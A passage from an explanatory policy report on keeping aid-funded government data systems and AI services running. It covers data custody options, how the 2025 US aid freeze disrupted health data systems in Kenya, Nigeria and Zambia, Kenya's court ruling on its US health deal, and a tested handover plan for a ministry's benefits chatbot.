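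| Key parts needed, out of six | Outside holders who must agree | Chance of blocking a legitimate government | Chance of letting in a hostile one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | Two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 6 | All three | 27% | 0.1% |

Requiring five of the six key parts to open the data is a reasonable middle course. The outside holders can't open it by themselves, and losing one part wouldn't lock it for good, as it would if all six were required. The assumption that the holders act independently is optimistic because donor governments often act together, so one outside holder should be something like a regional court or a university instead of another donor.

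Split custody suits archives and backups better than systems in daily use. A clerk who opens files all day needs a working key on her office's server, and whoever captures the office also gets that key. The key could expire every week unless the holders renew it, but then a missed renewal would stop the work. The ministry could keep payments going by storing the short payment list where staff can read it without the key.

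Local deletion needs no foreign help, so no donor can use it as a threat. But officials must act in time, and a deputy minister who orders it may look like a defeatist or a traitor. A written trigger, such as the loss of a named town, makes the order easier to give. Deletion can also hurt the people it should protect. American officials who cleared out their embassy in Kabul reportedly destroyed passports that Afghans had handed in for visas, which left the owners stranded. A thief could also delete records to hide the theft, as insiders did in Malawi's payment system. Two people from different offices should have to approve a deletion, and nobody should be able to delete payment totals.

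| Option | If a hostile group takes over | If a donor quarrels with a legitimate government | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor holds a switch | Protects people if the donor acts in time | The donor can stop the service | Dependence on the donor |
| Split custody | Protects archives, but not open files | Outside holders can lock archives if enough of them agree | Trustworthy holders and regular drills |
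| Local deletion | Protects people if officials act in time | No effect | Lost records, and a risk of abuse |
| Not collecting the data | Protects people without anyone acting | No effect | Some services become impossible |

The best way to protect data a service can do without is not to collect it, and this is the only option that works if the government falls without warning. A chatbot can explain general rules without identifying the user, and an identity card can prove who someone is without recording religion or ethnicity. Local deletion suits chat logs, recordings and scores, which lose their value within months. Split custody is worth the trouble for records that people will still need in twenty years, such as birth records and land titles.

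A switch controlled by one donor is easiest to justify for lists of soldiers, judges or police in a country where an armed group is advancing, and hardest to justify for everyday services. Even for those lists, the agreement should publicly define what would trigger the switch and limit it to the personal files, so that the donor can't also stop the payroll. The donor's control should lapse each year unless the country's parliament renews it.

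## Handing the system over and leaving

A donor can disappear as suddenly as a government. On 20 January 2025 the United States froze all its foreign aid and ordered nearly every health, education and nutrition project it funded abroad to stop work for 90 days. A waiver on 28 January let critical HIV treatment resume, but *A snapshot of how U.S. funding cuts impacted HIV care*, a study of one Kenyan county, found that staff and infrastructure were still affected. Devex's *The aid collapse is a stress test for locally built health tech* reports that the administration went on to cut 83 percent of programmes at USAID, its aid agency. Firms that ran health data systems with American funding had no time to hand them over, so the freeze is a harsh but useful test of what survives a sudden exit.

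### What stopped

The US HIV programme, PEPFAR, collected results from the clinics it supported in a database called DATIM. AVAC (2025), an HIV prevention campaign group, reports that the programme's data systems went offline in late January, so AVAC had to estimate the figures for the last quarter of 2024 from past growth. PEPFAR later released clinic data for 2025, but with gaps. amfAR's *South Africa PEPFAR 2025 Data Release* reports that, apart from measures for protecting babies, the only prevention data for South Africa were counts of new users of preventive drugs and male circumcisions.

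Kenya lost access to the records in KenyaEMR, its electronic medical record system, which holds the treatment histories of people with HIV and other long-term conditions. The health ministry managed the system, but a USAID-funded partner ran the server, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network. After the stop-work orders, civil society groups wrote to Kenya's data protection commissioner on 28 March 2025 that the ministry could no longer control or open the records and that clinics had gone back to paper registers. An HIV campaigner quoted in The Standard said some clinics were asking patients to bring in their labelled medicine bottles, or a sample tablet if they could not read the label, and warned that this could put people on the wrong drugs.

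The ministry replied on 4 April that the data was secure on its own servers and that the aid suspension had not affected them. But its 10 March report had listed KenyaEMR among the systems in trouble, and in June officials in HIV programmes were still saying that they lacked full access (Muchangi, 2025, *Duale wants health data moved to local servers*). The ministry and the officials could both be right if a copy of the data was safe but the officials could not log in. In *A Year After USAID*, Powell and Badiee (2026) describe the loss of access in Kenya and Zambia as temporary but do not say how long it lasted.

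The Standard put the total gap the Americans left in Kenyan health funding at 30.9 billion shillings. Information systems accounted for 140 million of that, less than half a percent, or about $1.1 million. Kenya could probably have found the money with a year's notice, but a few weeks was not enough time to take over a server that somebody else administered.

In Kebbi, a state in north-west Nigeria, a Nigerian consulting firm kept the data on HIV drug stocks and patients for a USAID project, on its own laptops and with its own staff. When the funding stopped, the state received no laptops, login details or lists, and officials no longer knew which drugs to order or where the need was greatest. The title of Osayi's *We Lost Access to Our Own Data* quotes Kangiwa Haruna, a public health doctor there. Osayi works for EngenderHealth, a charity that had worked with USAID and wanted the funding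 back, and so had an interest in showing the harm, but the detail about the laptops is specific and plausible. Using a Nigerian firm did not keep the data in the state's hands, because the firm worked for the project.

Some losses had little to do with software. *Impacts of US Bilateral Aid Disruptions on HIV Resurgence in Zambia* reports that PEPFAR had paid for four-fifths of the courier service that took patients' samples to laboratories, and that the service collapsed. Without couriers, even a perfectly maintained record system would have had few new test results to record.

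### What kept running

The strongest evidence of survival is for DHIS2, the University of Oslo's free, open-source software for health statistics. Each month, clinics enter totals such as malaria cases and vaccinations, or send them on paper to a district office that types them in. The health ministry can then compare districts, spot outbreaks and plan deliveries. Some countries also use DHIS2 for basic patient records.

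Seventy-five countries use DHIS2 nationally, including Somalia. Most rely on one of 23 local support groups, known as HISP groups, in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. These groups train ministry staff, adapt the software and help when something breaks. The Oslo team surveyed them informally after the freeze. DHIS2's *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* (2025) reports that every national system was still online and that ministries were still using them.

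The same article describes a less encouraging survey from February 2025. The Health Data Collaborative, a partnership of health agencies and donors, ran it and received 79 responses from 37 countries. Only 33.3 percent of the reported systems were fully operational, and the cuts had disrupted data management and reporting in 69.7 percent. Those percentages fit a total of 33 or 66 systems, so as few as 11 may have been fully operational.

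The surveys measured different things. About 90 percent of respondents to the February survey worked outside government, many presumably on projects that had just lost their funding. The survey had only about eight government responses for 37 countries, too few to judge national systems. The Oslo team asked about national systems but counted one as surviving if it was online, and a system can be online while nobody enters data. The team found some cases close to that. Data collection for programmes such as tuberculosis had stopped where US projects had paid the staff, and in some countries US agencies had paid the whole core technical team.

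The Oslo team also had a stake in the findings. It makes the software, depends largely on grants from global health funders, and used the article to ask for more investment. Both surveys took place within about two months of the freeze, too soon to detect systems that fail because nobody installs security updates. The surveys support only the conclusion that national reporting systems mostly kept running just after the freeze and that project systems often didn't.

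| System | Who ran it | What happened after the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| DATIM, the US HIV database | The US government | Offline from late January 2025, with partial data released later |
| KenyaEMR | Kenya's ministry, on a US-funded partner's server | Ministry lost access for a time, and some clinics returned to paper |
| Kebbi's stock and patient data | A contractor, on its own laptops | The state never received the data |
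| National DHIS2 systems | Ministry teams, with local support groups | Online, with gaps where US projects had paid the staff |

DATIM and KenyaEMR both went offline while national copies of DHIS2 kept running. DATIM runs on DHIS2 and KenyaEMR on OpenMRS, which are both open source, so the software licence doesn't explain the difference. Local people could log in to the surviving systems, and in countries such as Sri Lanka the government paid the full cost. But these systems were also simpler. Adding up monthly totals takes less computing and support than keeping a live record for every patient, so some of their resilience may come from the simpler task and not from local ownership. An AI assistant inside a patient record is closer to KenyaEMR than to a system that reports monthly totals.

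AI also lacks a support network like DHIS2's, which grew out of more than 30 years of work. If the Oslo team lost all its grants, countries would stop getting updates, but their installed copies of DHIS2 would still run, whereas a ministry using a hosted AI model has no installed copy to fall back on. Donors would probably do more for continuity by paying the HISP groups, which already know the ministries, to learn how to test and maintain AI tools than by funding another round of prototypes.

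### Whether Kenya's national reporting system also went down

According to several press reports, Kenya lost its national DHIS2 system, called KHIS, as well as KenyaEMR. If so, the claim that every national system stayed online is wrong.

*Impact of US funding cuts on HIV programmes in Kenya*, published on 1 April 2025 by UNAIDS, the UN's HIV agency, stated that KHIS "has been down" because of the cuts. Three days later, under a heading about the electronic medical records system, UNAIDS cited "media reports" as its source for the outage. Muchangi cited UNAIDS for the outage in a June article. TechCabal's opinion piece *Africa's digital dependency crisis* also stated it as fact. The claim may therefore have begun in the press, passed through UNAIDS and returned to the press with more authority.

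However, the Oslo team named KenyaEMR, not KHIS, as the system Kenya had lost. The ministry's March report listed KHIS among systems short of maintenance and technology, which does not mean it was offline. Most likely, people confused the two systems. But UNAIDS needed KHIS figures for its own reports, so it may have experienced a short outage first-hand.

### Kenya's records come home

Aden Duale, Kenya's health minister, told the World Health Assembly in May 2025 that African countries should run their own data systems. TechCabal's *Kenya plans to relocate health data from the US* lists seven platforms, including KenyaEMR and KHIS, that the ministry wanted to move to local servers.

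Njaaga (2026) reports in *Cloud push to keep patient data local reaches thousands of health facilities* that a year later Palladium, an international consulting firm, had moved KenyaEMR onto Amazon equipment inside Kenya. More than 2,300 facilities use the system. The equipment, called Outposts, is a set of Amazon computers installed in the customer's country that works as part of Amazon's cloud. It also runs the national store of patient data. Palladium promises that clinicians can open and update records when the network fails, and that the system logs every access.

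Records load faster, and a Kenyan court can send an officer to the building. But Amazon is still responsible for maintaining the hardware, installing security fixes and updating the software, according to Capital Business' *How AWS and Palladium are Powering 2,300 Clinics in Kenya* (2026). The equipment also stays connected to the wider cloud. Njaaga quotes an Amazon manager as saying that customers connect to the nearest Amazon region for management and operations.

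Palladium's position changed even less. Its Kenyan arm has carried out all three phases of KeHMIS, the American-backed project behind KenyaEMR, according to Boston University's *Summer in the Field*. The third phase was due to end in September 2026, according to KenyaHMIS's *About Kenya HMIS*, four months after the move was announced. George Owiso, the project's deputy director, told Cavano (2025) that the work had to shift from "foreign donor-led to government-led".

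The records have therefore moved, but it is less clear whether control of them has changed. To judge whether the ministry could survive another freeze, Kenyans would need to know who signs in as administrator, who holds the keys that decrypt the records, and who pays Amazon. The same answers would determine whether any AI tool added later could keep running, and Capital Business lists AI among the services that customers can run on this equipment. A good test would be for a ministry engineer to restore last week's records on a machine that neither Amazon nor Palladium controls.

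Bringing control of a system into the country doesn't settle who there controls it. Kahenda reported in *New digital system will improve hospital services, says Duale* that Kenya's government ordered all public hospitals to move to a new digital system in mid-2026. That autumn Murang'a county went to court to restore AfyaKE, one of the platforms on Duale's list. According to Gitonga, in *MoH dispute with Murang'a lands in court as digital system switches off*, the county claimed that patients' documents had disappeared after the system went off, and its governor blamed the national government's transition. If the records are gone, a nurse in Murang'a is no better off because the decision was made in Nairobi rather than Washington.

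### Money for medicines, access to data

In December 2025 Kenya became the first African country to sign a new kind of health agreement with the United States. The United States committed $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya $850 million. In their Carnegie Endowment paper *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, Munga and Mosero (2026) count 22 African countries that signed such agreements within three months.

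The agreements include a handover plan, which most earlier projects lacked. The United States keeps paying in full for medicines and frontline salaries for a year, and governments then take on the costs at a pace that depends on their income. American support also moves from running clinics to helping ministries run them. But for data systems, the template favors private companies' ready-made products over systems that governments design and manage. Later payments depend on results, which the donor needs data to check.

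Kenya's data-sharing agreement gave the United States access to national systems, including disease surveillance and electronic medical records, and covered genetic data from diseases. The Kenyan government promised to share only anonymous totals, but Munga and Mosero argue that analysts can often identify people by combining data sets, and that AI makes this easier. They also found no binding limit on reusing the data or passing them on, so the agreement neither allowed nor forbade using them to train AI models. Zimbabwe rejected its deal over data sharing, and Zambia questioned the data clauses in its own.

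A supporter of the U.S.-Kenya health funding deal who had attended some of the negotiations told The Standard that both sides had agreed to follow Kenyan data law, and that 20 years of American health funding had brought no breaches. This is a reasonable point about past conduct, but it gives Kenyans no remedy if that conduct changes. The Consumer Federation of Kenya, one of the petitioners against the deal, argued that Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall or restrict data once it had gone abroad, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026).

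One High Court judge suspended the sharing of personal health data within days of the signing, and another halted the whole agreement on 19 December, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch*. The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension on 12 May 2026. In reasons published in October, it said that patients who depended on the programme for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment might die while the case continued, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). It left the constitutional questions open.

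On 8 December 2026, Justice Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court declared both the health agreement and the data-sharing agreement void with immediate effect, because the government had signed them without the public participation, transparency and accountability that the constitution requires. KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026) reports the ruling; KELIN is the legal group that led the 2025 protest over KenyaEMR. The government asked for a 30-day suspension for diplomatic and legislative talks, but the judge refused, according to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026).

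The ruling protects Kenyans' right to a say in who sees their records, but it also puts money for medicines in doubt. Both results follow from the government signing the two agreements before publishing them. The agreements were on the health ministry's website by January 2026, according to JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026). Publishing the drafts first would have taken some weeks and might have saved the deal. If officials shared any data between May and December, the ruling may not bring it back.

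Kenya also has a data protection law, an active regulator, legal charities and judges willing to stop a $2.45 billion deal. In a country without these, the handover agreement has to provide more of the protection.

### The handover and its tests

Kangiwa writes that the handover in Kebbi should have included a transition plan, trained local staff, the data, and the devices with their passwords. That list is a good start, but someone can sign a certificate saying all of this was handed over when it wasn't, so each step also needs a pass-or-fail test.

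The timetable below is for a fictional ministry's benefits chatbot, which launches in January 2027 and whose donor leaves at the end of 2028. The dates and pass marks are judgements, and a real team should adjust them.

| When | Step | Test |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2027 | Accounts and passwords belong to the ministry | The owner locks out the implementer for a working day and the chatbot keeps answering |
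| By December 2027 | Two officers are on the civil payroll | The treasury has paid them three months in a row |
| By March 2028 | Contracts are in the ministry's name | The ministry reports a fault, gets it repaired and pays the invoice |
| April 2028 | Local staff repeat the error checks | Each marker finds at least 16 of 20 known wrong answers |
| June 2028 | A month without outside help | Staff repair three planted faults by themselves |
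| July–September 2028 | Repairs and one second attempt | The same tests again |
| 1 October 2028 | Decision | If every test has passed, the outsiders leave on 31 December; if not, the ministry begins the agreed shutdown |
| December 2029 | Outside review | A reviewer repeats the tests at short notice |

The handover follows the order in which things would fail if the donor left suddenly. Accounts come first because a lost password can stop the service within a day, while a missed salary takes a month or two to do so.

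The ministry needs the main login for the model, the cloud storage, the WhatsApp number, the web address and the program code. Each account's recovery settings are easy to forget. If the security code for a new login goes to a consultant's phone in Nairobi, the consultant still controls the account. The recovery address should be an office mailbox that two officials can open. Locking the implementer out for a day reveals any logins missing from the inventory, and it is far better to find them in the third month than in the twenty-fourth.

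Suppose the implementer pays its local engineer $1,500 a month, while each of the two officers in the chatbot's budget costs the ministry about $833 a month. The engineer will probably leave with the project rather than take that cut, so the ministry has to recruit people at its own rates and train them while the engineer is still there. Three salary payments in a row are better evidence that the ministry is funding a post than a letter of appointment, because a post can exist for years without a salary. A ministry under a hiring freeze can reassign existing officials, as long as their managers take other work away from them.

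In many aid projects, the supplier's contract is with the implementer, not the ministry. The contract can be transferred by novation, a three-way agreement that puts the ministry in the implementer's place on the same terms. Negotiating this nine months before the donor leaves gives the ministry time to look for another firm if the supplier wants a higher price. The second firm that runs the service in the yearly trial can quote a realistic price because it has recently done the work. The ministry should also check that it now receives the developer's notices about model retirements.

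By this stage local markers should have spent more than a year checking a weekly sample of the system's answers for errors, and the handover test is whether they judge those answers well. Comparing their marks with an expert's on ordinary answers is a weak test, because if 5 percent of answers are wrong, a marker who approves everything without reading will agree with the expert 95 percent of the time.

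A better test mixes 20 wrong answers that the chatbot gave during the project with 100 correct ones. To pass, a marker must find at least 16 of the wrong answers and reject no more than 10 of the correct ones, so a marker who rejects everything fails. A marker who normally catches 90 percent of errors has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least 16 of the wrong answers, while one who catches 60 percent has about a 5 percent chance. At 60 answers a day, the test takes two days and costs $180 for markers in three languages.

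With three good markers, there is about a one in eight chance that at least one fails through bad luck, so the timetable allows a second attempt with a fresh pile. The second attempt also raises a weak marker's chance of passing from about 5 percent to about 10 percent.

### A month alone

For one month, the implementer and the donor's advisers answer no questions. That is long enough to include one bill, one full data export and several weekly samples. Staff should write down every time they wanted to contact someone for help, including by informal message to an engineer they like, because those favours will stop too.

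A month without serious faults is weak evidence that a team can repair the system. If such faults arrive at random and average one every three months, a team that can't repair anything still has about a 72 percent chance of getting through a given month without one.

The implementer's engineer should plant three faults, on dates only the internal auditor knows, to test whether staff can repair them. One could be an access key that no longer works, which stops the live service until someone replaces it. Another could be a missing day of the log, which staff have to restore from the backup. The third could be an outdated benefit rule among the documents the model reads, and it should be planted in a test copy so that no claimant gets bad advice. The ministry should set a deadline for each repair beforehand, such as one working day for the key and a week for the outdated rule, because staff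 must first notice it.

The month also tests the staff's authority, because the owner has to apply the pause rule without a foreign adviser to share the blame. The auditor could add enough known wrong answers to one week's pile to reach the limit, then tell the owner it was a drill after the pause order goes out but before it takes effect.

### When a test fails

Everyone involved will want the ministry to pass the handover tests, because the donor wants a success to report, the implementer wants a reference, and the minister doesn't want to close a popular service. A body with no stake in the result, such as the national audit office, should therefore run the tests and publish the scores. As in a pilot, the implementer's final payment should not depend on a good result.

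If any test still fails on 1 October, the ministry follows the closing-down plan it agreed at the start. Three months is enough time to do this in an orderly way. Closing the whole service over one failed test would cut off thousands of people it helps, so if only one language fails, the ministry can close the chatbot in that language and keep the others, provided it offers those speakers the recordings or a phone line. An unpaid officer or an inaccessible account affects every language, so either failure should close the whole service. If the donor prefers to stay another year, it should announce this with a new date and new money, because repeated short extensions leave the staff no reason to finish.

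A shutdown rule doesn't suit a system that patients can't safely do without. The Court of Appeal let Kenya's health deal proceed partly because interrupted treatment can't be undone. Patient records instead need a fallback that works without the system. Each clinic could print a monthly list with each patient's drug, dose and next appointment, which is the information missing at the Kenyan clinics that had to ask for medicine bottles. But a printed list of people with HIV is dangerous if the wrong people see it, so clinics need to lock it away, use codes instead of names where staff can manage them, and destroy the previous month's copy. An AI tool attached to the records can still be shut down if it fails, since clinicians can treat patients without it.

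### If the donor goes early

A two-year timetable would not have helped a ministry whose donor stopped work in the first month. A ministry can prepare for that by holding a small reserve. In the chatbot's budget, model use, WhatsApp replies, hosting and connectivity cost $34,200 a year once the free replies end, so a three-month reserve would be $8,550. If the donor pays this into a ministry account at launch, the chatbot can keep answering after a stop-work order, as long as the accounts for these services are already in the ministry's name.

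The grant agreement should state that the ministry keeps the reserve if the donor ends the project early. It should also let the implementer spend its last 30 days handing over data and passwords, even after an order to stop all other work. A donor government may refuse these terms or break them. Steps that don't depend on the donor's promise are better protection, and the cheapest is the monthly copy of the data and logs. If Kebbi had received this copy, it would have lost at most a few weeks of stock figures.

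Every quarter, the owner can also ask the team what would stop within a day, a month and a year if the outsiders left immediately. The list will be long at first. If it is no shorter after a year, that is a warning that the ministry is becoming dependent on the outsiders, and it still has a year to change course.

### A year later

Systems that pass their checks at handover can still decay as officers move to other posts and rules change. In Malawi, budgeting for the nurse hotline was still a problem about a year after the government took it over, which nobody could have known at the handover.

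Before its grant closes, the donor has to put the fee for a review after the handover in a separate account that the audit office controls. The reviewer should not come from the implementer or the supplier. In a week or two, the reviewer can look at recent payslips, ask the owner to log in, give the markers a fresh pile with 20 known errors, and rerun the original test questions on the model version now in use. The reviewer should also phone some claimants, because a chatbot can pass every test after people have stopped using it.

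If the review finds that the chatbot is running but nobody is marking its answers, the official named in the closing-down plan should pause it that week and restart it only when the markers have passed again. By then the donor will have no payments left to withhold, so the agreement should require the reviewer's report to go to parliament and the press on the same day it goes to the ministry.
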